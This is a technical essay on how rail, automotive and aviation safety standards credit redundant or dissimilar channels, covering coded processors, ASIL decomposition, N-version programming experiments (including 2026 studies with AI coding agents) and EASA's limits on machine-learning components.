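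The hardware requirements are similar. For SIL 3 and SIL 4 systems, EN 50129 highly recommends four architectures, and a supplier needs to choose at least one: inherent fail-safety, reactive fail-safety, two channels with a fail-safe comparison, or two technically different channels with a fail-safe comparison. Only the last requires dissimilar hardware.

### The coded processor

French engineers devised the coded processor, a way to detect many of these faults with one processor and one version of the program. According to Le Rail (2021), the consortium building a train control system called SACEM developed it in the 1980s.

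The processor stores numbers in a coded form that a fault is very likely to make invalid. A simple code multiplies every number by a constant, such as 97. The numbers 5 and 7 become 485 and 679, and their sum is 1,164, which is 97 times 12. If a hardware fault flips one bit of the sum, the result is no longer a multiple of 97, so a checker can detect the error without repeating the calculation.

Checking only that a result is a multiple of 97 wouldn't catch a processor that added the wrong two numbers, because their sum would also be a multiple of 97. The full method therefore gives each variable its own signature and includes a time stamp, so that using the wrong variable or an out-of-date value also makes the code invalid. A separate device checks the code and cuts the output if the code is invalid. Under EN 50129, this is reactive fail-safety.

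According to *Vital Software* (Dollé, 2006), an account of the method at Siemens Transportation Systems, the processor detects any run-time error caused by a hardware failure or a compiler mistake, then puts the unit into a safe state. A corrupted number could still match a valid code by chance and go undetected, but longer codes can make this extremely unlikely.

The coded processor ensures that the computer executes the source code correctly. It does not detect mistakes in the source code, such as a plus sign typed instead of a minus sign. Siemens therefore combines it with the B method, in which engineers turn a mathematical specification into code step by step, proving that each step is equivalent to the one before. Mistakes in the specification can still go undetected.

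Two teams writing separate programs from that specification would have the same problem. For a supplier who would otherwise pay for two versions, the French approach looks at least as convincing, because it relies on a proof and a check instead of the hope that two teams made different mistakes. It depends on the proof tools being correct and on engineers being able to specify the task mathematically.

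### ASIL decomposition

Cars have much less duplicated equipment. *Experience with ASIL Decomposition* (2011), a set of slides, gives a single fuel pump and a single battery as examples, and says the industry accepts the lack of duplication because of cost. A manufacturer can instead look for two different parts of the car that could each prevent the same hazard.

The manufacturer can then apply ASIL decomposition under Part 9 of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars. Decomposition replaces one safety requirement with two redundant ones, each sufficient to achieve the safety goal alone. The manufacturer assigns them to two sufficiently independent parts of the design, which can then have lower ASILs. If the parts aren't independent enough, both requirements keep the original ASIL (*ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2019). ISO published the current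 edition of the standard, *Road vehicles*, in December 2018 and has marked it for revision.

A manufacturer can split an ASIL D requirement in three ways:

- D(D) and QM(D)
- C(D) and A(D)
- B(D) and B(D)

QM stands for quality management, the ordinary care a manufacturer takes over parts with no safety requirement. The splits are easy to remember if QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, because each pair then adds up to 4.

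In a label such as ASIL B(D), the first letter is the level for developing that part, and the letter in brackets is the level before the split. An engineer who wants to reuse a B(D) controller from an old design can see that it was half of a pair and met the ASIL D requirement only together with the other half. The manufacturer also has to integrate and test the two halves at the original level.

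### Splitting an emergency-braking requirement

Suppose a car can brake automatically to avoid a collision, but the driver is still responsible for watching the road. If the car brakes hard when the road ahead is clear, the vehicle behind may hit it. Suppose the manufacturer's hazard analysis therefore assigns ASIL D to the requirement that the system must not do this.

The car has a controller that reads a radar, estimates the time to collision and requests braking. The manufacturer adds a monitor with its own laser rangefinder. The monitor closes a switch to let the request through only if it also calculates that a collision is close. Both the controller and the monitor now have to be wrong for the car to brake on a clear road. If they disagree, the system turns off automatic braking and warns the driver, who can still brake with the pedal.

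The manufacturer could develop both the controller and the monitor to ASIL B, written B(D). It might prefer to develop the monitor to D(D) and the controller to QM(D), particularly if the controller is complicated and its software changes often. The safety case would then assume that the controller could command braking at any moment, and would rely on the monitor to prevent unwanted braking. The manufacturer could also develop the monitor to C(D) and the controller to A(D).

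The unit that operates the brakes comes after the switch. An error in this unit could brake the car without any request, so it stays at ASIL D.

The same monitor makes the opposite hazard, failing to brake when there is an obstacle, more likely, because either the controller or the monitor can now prevent braking. The manufacturer may be able to accept that because the driver is watching and can brake. If nobody were watching, the manufacturer would need a design in which either channel could apply the brakes, but then either channel could also brake on a clear road. The split therefore can't be justified for both hazards with a single pair of channels.

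### Looking for dependent failures

Before claiming the lower levels, the manufacturer has to analyse dependent failures. These include common-mode failures and cascading failures, where a fault in one channel causes the other to fail. However, according to exida's *ISO 26262 independence and related terms*, one part can cause failures in another and still be free from interference, provided that those failures don't violate a safety goal.

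The channels in the example share a battery. If it goes flat, the controller can't command braking and the switch stays open, which doesn't violate the requirement. A voltage surge is more worrying because it might make the controller command braking and also jam the monitor's switch closed. The manufacturer could fit separate surge protection to each channel, then test whether it works.

If both channels also get the car's speed from the same wheel sensors, a false reading could make both wrongly calculate that the car will soon hit a distant lorry. The monitor could instead calculate the closing speed from its own distance measurements.

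Development mistakes can also affect both programs, which might share a compiler, a code library or a programmer who misunderstood the specification. *ASIL Decomposition*, a set of anonymous engineering notes, lists countermeasures such as writing one program in C and the other in Ada, or hiring a different software supplier for the second channel. Neither would help if the manufacturer forgot to tell either supplier about metal plates in the road, so the manufacturer needs to compare the requirements as well as the code.

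### What decomposition leaves unchanged

Decomposition into B(D) and B(D) only reduces the assurance level required of each channel. It does not assign either channel a failure probability, so it gives no basis for multiplying two such probabilities to conclude that the pair is very reliable.

ISO 26262 covers random hardware failures separately, in Part 5. The British edition, BSI's *Road vehicles*, covers the hardware metrics and the evaluation of whether random failures could violate a safety goal. The targets for random failures stay at the original level after a split. In the braking example, the controller and monitor hardware together must still meet the ASIL D target of fewer than $10^{-8}$ dangerous failures per hour. The manufacturer can't use the weaker ASIL B target for each channel, or multiply two ASIL B targets and claim $10^{-14}$.

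Redundancy can still help to meet the hardware target. If the controller's chip and the monitor's chip fail independently, the calculation can account for the need for both to fail. This benefit comes from the hardware analysis and does not depend on splitting the ASIL.

Many car microcontrollers contain two identical processor cores that run the same program in lockstep, with a comparator checking their outputs. Analog Devices, a chip maker, describes this duplication as the most common way to detect failures in part of a chip. If a transistor breaks in one core, the outputs differ and the chip can shut down. The comparator cannot detect a mistake in the program, because it affects both cores alike. Lockstep cores are therefore good evidence for meeting the hardware targets, but they do not justify splitting the ASIL of the software. According to *Experience with ASIL Decomposition*, the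 two parts of a split are nearly always diverse in practice.

### Comparing the three sectors

Aviation and automotive practice are less alike than their level letters suggest. Both accept two level B items in place of one at the strictest level, but B is one step below the strictest level in aviation and two steps below it in cars. For a catastrophic failure condition, aviation's ARP4754B also requires the partner of a level A item to be at level C or above, whereas the partner of an ASIL D part does not need a safety level.

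| | Aviation | Rail | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for dissimilar channels | A lower assurance level for some or all of the channels, from a fixed set of combinations | A less demanding failure rate for each independent function, and a lower SIL to match | A lower ASIL for systematic faults, from a fixed set of splits; hardware targets don't change |
| Independence needed | Different functions and requirements to protect against requirement errors; separate development to protect against design and coding errors | No dangerous common cause, random or systematic; different approaches or technology, with each function able to prevent the hazard alone | No common-mode or cascading failure that would violate the safety goal; each part able to achieve the goal alone |
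| Safe state | Usually none in flight, so another channel has to take over | Usually a stopped train or a red signal | Depends on the function; often switching it off and warning the driver |

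## The argument that software diversity earns no number

In aviation, rail and cars, an applicant who wants credit for dissimilar channels has to argue that one design error is unlikely to defeat both, but usually doesn't have to say how unlikely. Multiplying the failure probabilities of separately written programs, as engineers do with hardware parts, is not a reliable way to get that number.

Sceptics reply that separate development does not justify this multiplication. Most accept that a second program usually helps, but they object to putting a figure on the benefit before anyone has measured it.

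The argument grew out of N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification, all the versions run on every input, and a voter selects the majority answer. Its leading advocate, Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, conjectured that teams working independently would rarely make errors that coincide. Some practitioners took this to mean that the versions would fail independently in the statistical sense, which can be tested.

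### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that independently written programs fail independently. They used 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a Pascal program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program read simulated radar reflections as points, checked fifteen mostly geometric conditions, such as whether some of the points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

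A program entered the experiment once it had passed 200 random tests. Each program got a different set, because a common set might have filtered out faults that the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program. They counted a failure if any of a program's 241 outputs differed from the reference.

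The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together, and on two of those inputs eight did. Given how often each program failed by itself, independence predicts about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Knight and Leveson measured the gap with the statistic

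$$z = \frac{K - nP}{\sqrt{nP(1-P)}}$$

where $K$ is the number of inputs on which two or more programs failed, $n$ is the number of inputs, and $P$ is the probability of such an input under independence. A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. They got 100.51.

Some pairs failed together far more often than others. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of those and 613 others. Version 6, from Virginia, failed on 1,149 inputs and version 19, from Irvine, on 264, but they never failed on the same input. Multiplying the failure rates predicts about 0.3 joint failures in a million inputs for each pair. All four programs had passed their acceptance tests, and each pair came from students 3,000 miles apart who didn't know each other, so a buyer couldn't have told from how the programs were developed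 which pair to choose.

Many of the shared mistakes were about geometry. A program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking that the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case, which made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, always on inputs where the first failed too. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the programs' limited precision. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification for these mistakes, since an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities.

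### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee had already shown in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) why this should be expected, assuming only that some inputs are harder to get right than others.

Of all the people who might be hired to write the program, let $\theta(x)$, the difficulty of input $x$, be the fraction whose programs would fail on $x$. In use, inputs arrive at random, some more often than others. A program by a randomly chosen author then fails on a random input with probability $E[\theta]$, the average difficulty.

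Now choose two authors separately and keep them apart. On any particular input $x$, their programs fail independently, so both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. No amount of separation between the teams could improve on that. Averaging over the inputs gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The term $E[\theta]^2$ is the probability that both programs fail on the same input if their failures are independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard, apart from inputs that never arise in use. So even perfectly separate teams will, on average, produce programs that fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

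Suppose that $\theta$ is 0.1 on 1% of inputs and zero on the rest. One program fails with probability $0.01 \times 0.1$, or one in 1,000. Both fail with probability $0.01 \times 0.1^2$, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times the one in a million that independence would give. This happens even though the teams never communicated. If the first program fails, the input must be in that 1%, where the second program has a 10% chance of failing rather than its overall 0.1%.

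The average difficulty alone doesn't settle how often both programs fail:

| Chance that a program fails | One program fails | Both programs fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 on every input | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 on 1% of inputs, otherwise zero | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 on 0.1% of inputs, otherwise zero | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

An engineer who has tested programs one at a time, and found that they fail once in 1,000 inputs, cannot tell which of these rows applies. In the last row, every author makes the same mistake, so the second program adds no protection.

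Adding versions reduces failures less than independence would predict. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. If versions failed independently, a majority vote among five would bring the failure probability below $10^{-9}$. When inputs varied in difficulty by an amount they considered reasonable, reaching that level took seventeen versions. If more than half of all programmers would get a particular input wrong, adding versions makes a wrong majority on that input more likely.

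To estimate $\theta$ for the formula, a manufacturer would need a large number of separately written programs for the same job. Programming competitions attract that many. In *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, van der Meulen and Revilla (2008) analysed 36,123 programs written to one specification. A manufacturer with two versions of its braking software can't estimate $\theta$ this way. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) therefore conclude that if two programs each fail once in 1,000 demands, nobody can infer that the pair fails once in a million, so the pair's reliability has to be measured directly.

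### Using different methods on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee's two authors come from the same population. Airbus did something different when it gave its primary and secondary computers different specifications and programming methods, and Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) extends the model to cover such cases. If one team uses method A and the other uses method B, each method has its own difficulty function, and

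$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If the inputs that are hard under method A are easy under method B, two versions, one built with each method, will fail together less often than independence predicts. An applicant who could show this could justifiably multiply the two failure probabilities, and the product would be a conservative estimate of the probability that both fail.

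Suppose each method in the earlier example has its own hard 1% of inputs. If the two sets don't overlap, the programs never fail together. If 1% of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, the programs fail together as often as independent programs would. If 10% are, they fail together ten times as often as that. Showing that the methods have mostly different weaknesses is therefore not enough, because an input that is hard for A must be no more likely than any other input to be hard for B.

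With these failure rates, an applicant who assumes independence can understate the probability of joint failure by nearly one in a thousand, but can overstate it by at most one in a million.

Littlewood and Miller found a negative correlation in data from one experiment, where the researchers had planted the errors. Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived, and establishing the correlation took 13 programs written by one method and 29 by the other. In the data from Knight and Leveson's experiment, the correlation was positive. The reviewers saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project. Engineers may know which mistakes a programming language or test method tends to let through, but they seldom know how often those mistakes will cause failures in service. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software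 designs*, concluded that too little was known to support any strong general recommendation on making programs more diverse.

The model does support a weaker preference for diversity. If methods A and B are equally good on average, two programs, one made with each method, should fail together less often than two made with the same method, at least where either program can keep the system safe by itself. But if B is much worse than A, its programs may fail so often that an A and B pair is less reliable than two A programs, even though B's programs fail most often on different inputs from A's.

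Littlewood and colleagues apply the same reasoning to channels that do different jobs with different sensors. Aviation and rail treat these differences as strong evidence of independence. Two sensors that work on different physical principles are unlikely to break for the same reason, but the programs that process their readings may still fail on the same occasion. For example, a rare, fast-moving emergency could be hard to program for, whichever sensor detects it.

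### Was the experiment fair?

Avizienis and several former students thought that Knight and Leveson had tested a poor imitation of N-version programming. They complained of a "casual programming process" with classroom programmers, no imposed development standard and an acceptance test of only 200 cases. The problem was also small, with a six-page specification. In a later UCLA experiment, six teams wrote programs in six languages from a 64-page specification. The 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

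Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting their results. They wrote that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also wrote that the students had done their own testing before the 200 test cases were run, and that those cases served only to decide which programs could enter the experiment. They argued that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because different faults, sometimes in apparently unrelated parts of two programs, can make both fail on the same input. They were not surprised that the UCLA programs contained few identical faults, because the long specification had spelled out the algorithms and the teams had checked their programs against each other at fixed points, so the designs were nearly the same.

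The most convincing part of the reply is a NASA-sponsored replication, in which four universities produced 20 versions of another program using a development method close to UCLA's. John Kelly, one of the critics, took part. The group ran the versions on about 900,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently. This result makes it hard to maintain that a more disciplined process would have removed the correlation. However, the programs in all these experiments were small and written by students, and Knight and Leveson said that their result might not extend to other applications.

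Mark Joseph, another of the former students, made an objection that deserves more weight than it got. He would count only matching wrong answers as a system failure, because when two versions give different wrong answers to the same input, the voter can at least detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has failed too, and that by Joseph's standard a program that always aborted would be perfectly reliable.

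That is right for an aircraft in flight, but much less so for a railway signal, which can turn red when its two computers disagree. Counts of joint failures may therefore understate how much dissimilar programs help a system with a safe state. The understatement is smaller where the output is a simple yes or no, such as whether to show green, because there is only one wrong answer and two programs that both get it wrong will agree.

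### The gain that remains

Correlated failures reduce the benefit of a second or third program but do not necessarily eliminate it. Hatton (1997) argued in *N-version design versus one good version* that several independently developed channels are still significantly better than a single program written to the best current standard, and that they are cost-effective in the long run where failures are expensive.

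Knight and Leveson's data show that software diversity can bring a worthwhile improvement in reliability, though a much smaller one than independent failures would give. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) calculated the average failure rate of their 27 programs and of every possible group of three voting by majority. The average program failed on about 698 inputs in a million and the average group on about 37, a 19-fold improvement. Multiplying the programs' individual failure rates, as if they failed independently, would have predicted an improvement of more than 600-fold, which is too high by a factor of more than 30.

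A new project can't assume the 19-fold improvement either. In NASA's experiment, the improvement from having three programs vote ranged from 2-fold to 64-fold, depending on which sensor failures the researchers simulated. Hatton's argument also requires the improvement to grow as the individual programs get better, but in the NASA data it was smallest in the condition where the programs were most reliable. In Knight and Leveson's data, leaving out the four worst programs cut the improvement to 7-fold, while leaving out the fifteen worst raised it to 92-fold. Littlewood and colleagues admit that neither experiment was designed to answer this question, but they had no way to predict which trend a new project would follow.

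The improvement may be smaller in safety-critical software, which gets far more testing than student programs do. Popov and Littlewood's *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (2004) examines a trade-off in debugging, which makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse. If testers tend to overlook what programmers overlooked, they will remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

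Cost used to limit these experiments, but AI coding agents have made new ones cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to agents built on 23 models from several companies and asked each to write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed all 200 acceptance tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

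Most of the faulty programs contained a version of the same mistake. To test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they computed the circle that passes through all three. That isn't always the smallest circle that contains them, and it can be enormous if the points are nearly in a line. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several vendors' agents.

Ron and colleagues also formed every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a group, and they take this as strong evidence that the technique is useful. The averages conceal that voting protected very well against one unusually bad program but did nothing when two of the three had made the same common mistake. About 68% of the groups never failed, and the worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program.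 But at the 95th percentile, a group still failed 419 times, barely fewer than the 429 for a single program.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered many more tasks, using programs from twelve models on 224 contest-style problems. Most of the models were small or no longer current. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed, and voting among five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from one model, the figure was below 30%. Telling a model to be unconventional made little difference. Failures were more strongly correlated on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict if those inputs are hard for most programs.

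### Credit without multiplication

One benefit of diversity needs no experiment. Suppose that a system has two copies of a program, either of which can shut down a reactor or stop a train. Replace one copy with a different program. The system now fails only on inputs where both programs fail, and those are all inputs on which the original would have failed anyway. As long as the original stays and the rest of the system works, the replacement can't make a dangerous failure more likely. It may well make one much less likely, and it insures against the original turning out to be unusually bad. (It can cause more false alarms, and the argument doesn't carry over to majority voting, where two bad programs can outvote a good one.)

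This guarantee holds only if the original program stays as good as it was. Airbus ensured this by developing every flight control computer to level A and treating dissimilarity as an extra. An applicant who uses the second program to justify developing both to level B is instead comparing two ordinary programs with one better program, which is Hatton's question. The answer depends on how much reliability is lost at the lower level and how much the pairing restores, and nobody has measured either for certified software. An authority can still reasonably judge that two level B programs are good enough, particularly when level B omits so few of level A's objectives under aviation's rules, but that is a judgement about engineering practice and does not provide a failure rate.

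Multiplying the two programs' failure probabilities is much harder to justify. The applicant would need evidence of how often the two programs fail together, and Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't supply it at the rates required for life-critical systems. Without that evidence, the only safe figure for the pair is the better program's failure probability. If testing shows that each program fails on no more than one demand in 100,000, the applicant can claim one in 100,000 for the two together.

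## Aviation authorities: no assurance reduction for learned components

Aviation authorities accept two independent level B programs in place of one at level A, but EASA does not yet allow this substitution for learned components. For now, it does not accept learned components at level A or B, whatever the applicant pairs them with.

EASA set out these limits in its 2024 concept paper, which covers machine-learning systems that assist pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff or share tasks with them. The paper is guidance and has no legal force, but applicants can't ignore it, because EASA has already applied its first two concept papers on AI to certification projects through special conditions. These are extra requirements that an authority imposes when the ordinary rules don't cover a novel feature of a design.

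### A ceiling and a ban on reduction

In aviation, an "item" is a piece of hardware or software with its own assurance level. A machine-learning constituent can contain several items. For example, a runway detector might consist of conventional software that crops the camera image, a trained network that marks the runway's corners, and further conventional software that rejects any shape that couldn't be a runway.

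EASA will initially accept only constituents that contain no item at level A or B. The highest remaining level is C, which is required for a single item whose failure would be major. A learned component therefore can't be the only thing preventing a hazardous or catastrophic outcome.

EASA also rules out assurance level reduction for items within a constituent. Suppose a wrong output from the runway detector would be major, so the detector needs level C. Under the ordinary rules, the applicant might argue that the network and the shape check are independent and develop both to level D, but EASA wants both at level C.

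Constituents of the same system can still have different assurance levels. A network that detects other aircraft might need level C, while one that suggests radio frequencies to the pilot might need only level D.

These limits concern the harm a component could do. EASA separately grades how much a component decides for itself, from AI level 1A, where the system helps a person take in information, to 3B, where it acts without human oversight. A system can be low on one scale and high on the other. For example, a display that only shows pilots where the runway is belongs at level 1A, but if it showed the runway in the wrong place in fog, everyone on board could die.

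### Why EASA stops at level C

EASA gives two reasons. It has little experience of how its guidance works in operation, and there is still no agreed means of compliance for some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. A means of compliance is a method the authority accepts for showing that an applicant has met a requirement.

The missing methods mostly concern what EASA calls learning assurance, the controlled process for collecting data, training a model and testing it. One of its objectives is for applicants to calculate a limit on how much worse the model could perform on new data than on the data used to develop it. This limit may well be too loose to be useful, in which case EASA suggests that applicants constrain the training further or change the design of the system around the model.

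*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) finds that regulators still offer no guidelines on which tools and methods to use for EASA's objectives. An applicant at level A would face the strictest version of these requirements with no agreed way to meet them.

The same problem is a good reason to refuse reduction. Replacing one level C item with two level D items makes sense only if people have some idea of how good level D items are. For conventional software, decades of service provide that evidence. Nobody has a comparable record for networks developed to level D, so a rule for combining them would be a guess.

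This is a difference of degree, though, because the permitted combinations for conventional software also rest on engineering judgement. EASA is in effect saying it doesn't yet have enough experience to judge learned components similarly, which seems fair.

### Asking for a failure rate instead

EASA is stricter than usual about assurance levels for learned components. Where the safety assessment is quantitative, it also requires the applicant to estimate how often the learned component will fail in each relevant way, which aviation doesn't require for conventional software.

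The suggested method starts from the model's error on the data used to develop it, $E_{\text{in}}$. The error to expect on new data is

$$E_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{in}} + \text{generalisation gap}$$

Suppose a network misplaces the runway in one training image in 1,000, and the applicant can show that the gap between its error rates on training images and new images is no more than four in 1,000. The safety assessment should assume that the network misplaces the runway in up to five new images in 1,000.

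EASA warns that this is an average. A network that is wrong five times in 1,000 overall could be wrong one time in ten when the sun is low and almost never otherwise. The applicant therefore has to look for the conditions in which errors concentrate, then either restrict the system's use in them or add a design feature to handle them.

Conventional software around the network can lower the estimated probability of a wrong position without changing the network's assurance level. If the shape check rejects four out of five misplaced runways, only one image in 1,000 gives the pilot a wrong position. The rejected images produce no position, which the applicant has to assess as a different failure. The applicant does not need to assume that the network and the check fail independently, because it can run both on the same images and count the wrong positions that get through.

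When an applicant duplicates a function in independent items to improve reliability, EASA wants the applicant to take particular care to confirm that the improvement is real, for instance by checking that the items' errors are uncorrelated. If two detectors each miss the runway in 1,000 of 100,000 test images and their errors are uncorrelated, both should miss it in about ten of those images. If both miss it in 200, the pair fails 20 times as often as it would with uncorrelated errors.

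Comparing errors adds to ordinary common-mode analysis because it can expose a shared weakness that nobody thought to list. However, EASA does not specify how many images the applicant should use, how to choose them, or how much correlation would disqualify a pair.

A conventional dissimilar pair can earn a lower assurance level, but the applicant can rarely claim credit for multiplying the two failure probabilities. For learned components, EASA rules out the lower level, at least within a constituent, but leaves some room for a claim about probabilities if the applicant has measured them. That room may be small, because EASA also acknowledges that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs more research.

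### The industry draft

ARP6983/ED-324, the guideline that SAE International and EUROCAE are drafting, has the same ceiling for aircraft, so applicants can't use it above level C. The two bodies say the ceiling guards against the uncertainties of a new technology. The first issue covers only supervised models, which learn from examples labelled with the right answer, and only if they stop learning before they enter service.

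Air traffic systems on the ground use two other scales, AL and SWAL, in which 1 is the strictest level. Here EASA and the industry draft differ:

| | Aircraft | Air traffic, AL scale | Air traffic, SWAL scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest level EASA will initially accept | C | AL 4 | SWAL 3 |
| Strictest level the draft guideline covers | C | AL 3 | SWAL 2 |

EASA's comparison of the scales puts level C, AL 3 and SWAL 2 in the same column. EASA therefore accepts learned components at level C in an aircraft but not at the corresponding levels on the ground. Its reasons for the limits, inexperience and missing methods, apply equally to both, so they don't explain the difference. A supplier could follow the industry guideline for an air traffic system at SWAL 2 and still build one that EASA won't initially accept.

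SAE's first ballot on the guideline ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. In August of that year, the drafting group was aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE still listed the guideline as a draft in late October 2026. A second issue is supposed to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. EUROCAE plans a separate report for June 2027 on what that would require.

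### A level A channel with a learned partner

The ban on reducing assurance is short, and it isn't obvious how it applies when a learned component is paired with a conventional one outside the learned component's boundary. Whether aviation authorities give any credit for such a pair depends on how the ban is interpreted.

Suppose an aircraft lands automatically in fog. A conventional channel, developed to level A, steers by the runway's radio beam. A learned channel, developed to level C, finds the runway in images from an infrared camera. If the two channels give conflicting runway positions, the aircraft abandons the landing and climbs away, which is safe. It touches down beside the runway, a catastrophic failure, only if the conventional channel steers wrongly and the learned channel does not detect the error.

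Under ARP4754B, an applicant may protect against a catastrophic failure with one member at level A and an independent one at level C, so this design would be acceptable if both channels were conventional. It also stays within EASA's ceiling, since nothing in the learned channel is above level C, but the ban on assurance reduction for learned components is an obstacle.

On a narrow reading, the ban applies only inside the constituent, and the design is acceptable. The safety analysis works down from the whole system and assigns the learned channel level C. After that, the applicant can't use the shape check, or anything else in the constituent, to justify developing part of it to level D.

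On a broad reading, the ban applies whenever an item in the constituent is assigned a lower level because it is paired with another. The learned channel is one of only two defences against a catastrophe, and it can be at level C only because the other is at level A. If that counts as a reduction, the design is unacceptable. The applicant can't fix it by raising the learned channel's level, because the ceiling excludes levels A and B.

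The applicant might get around the broad reading by not relying on the learned channel. A conventional channel at level A already has the level required of a single member when the failure would be catastrophic. The applicant could then present the camera as an extra and set its level by the harm its own errors could cause. If the worst it can do is make the aircraft abandon a good landing, level C may be more than enough, without any reduction in assurance. But the applicant would have to meet the remaining safety requirements without the camera. No single hardware failure can be allowed to cause a catastrophe, so the conventional channel would probably need a second set of hardware. The camera might still prevent accidents, but the applicant would get no certification credit for that.

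The two readings also give different answers for other designs:

| Design | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic failure: conventional channel at A, learned channel at C, both relied on | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
| Catastrophic failure: conventional channel at A, learned channel added without credit | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Catastrophic failure: conventional channel at B, learned channel at B | Not acceptable | Not acceptable |
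| Hazardous failure: two independent learned channels at C | Acceptable | Not acceptable |

The last row matters most. A function whose failure would be hazardous normally requires level B if a single item performs it, or level C for each of two independent items. If the narrow reading is right, EASA's text already allows two learned channels to share such a function, even though neither would be allowed to perform it alone, provided the applicant can show they are independent.

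EASA's wording favours the narrow reading. EASA tells applicants to allocate levels "down to the AI/ML constituent level" and prohibits reducing levels for items "within" constituents. It also allows different constituents to have different levels, although this might only apply to constituents with different functions. Its reasoning, however, favours the broad reading. If too little is known about what level C achieves for a neural network, it makes no difference whether the item paired with the network is inside the same constituent or in a separate one.

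The industry draft is similarly ambiguous about when it can be used. SAE International and EUROCAE rule out using the draft if the "outcome" of the functional hazard assessment is above level C. That assessment classifies failures by severity before anyone has chosen a design, so this wording would exclude automatic landing from the start. But they state the limit as an item level, which an applicant can assign only after choosing the design, and the learned item in the example is at level C, within the limit.

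An applicant with this design would have to ask EASA how the rules apply. EASA can raise points from the concept paper in a certification review item, a document in which it and the applicant settle that question for one project. Others would not necessarily learn the answer.

### Proposals since 2024

EASA has since started turning the 2024 concept paper into rules. It has to bring the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI into aviation law, and *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this work, uses the concept paper as the basis for the rules.

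The first proposal, NPA 2025-07, appeared on 10 November 2025 and contains general specifications for all of aviation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA describes it as "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems" and preventing safety-related systems from learning in service. A ceiling on criticality therefore remains in some form, but EASA did not name the levels in that article or mention assurance level reduction.

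A second proposal would adapt the general framework to each part of aviation. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), EASA planned to issue it in 2026, but Ryan was still describing it as a future step in September. This proposal may be the better place to clarify what the ban means, since aircraft and air traffic systems have different rules for allocating assurance levels. EASA intends to amend both sets of rules, according to the terms of reference.

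EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June and took comments on it until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicitly stated knowledge) and operations in which the human is remote or absent.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the new draft's opening chapters, says the draft also contains a different kind of reduction. EASA could lower an AI system's required assurance level by one step if the applicant shows that the system makes operations safer overall and a special EASA board approves. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures, and the assurance level could not fall below a set minimum.

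Under what EASA calls a net safety benefit, the assurance level would fall because the system prevents other accidents, even if nothing catches its own mistakes. This is separate from redundancy, where ARP4754B allows a lower level because another channel can catch the error. For example, a system that warns pilots of collisions they would otherwise miss could be well worth having even if it occasionally gives dangerous advice. A safety assessment that counts only the harm from its failures would leave out that benefit.

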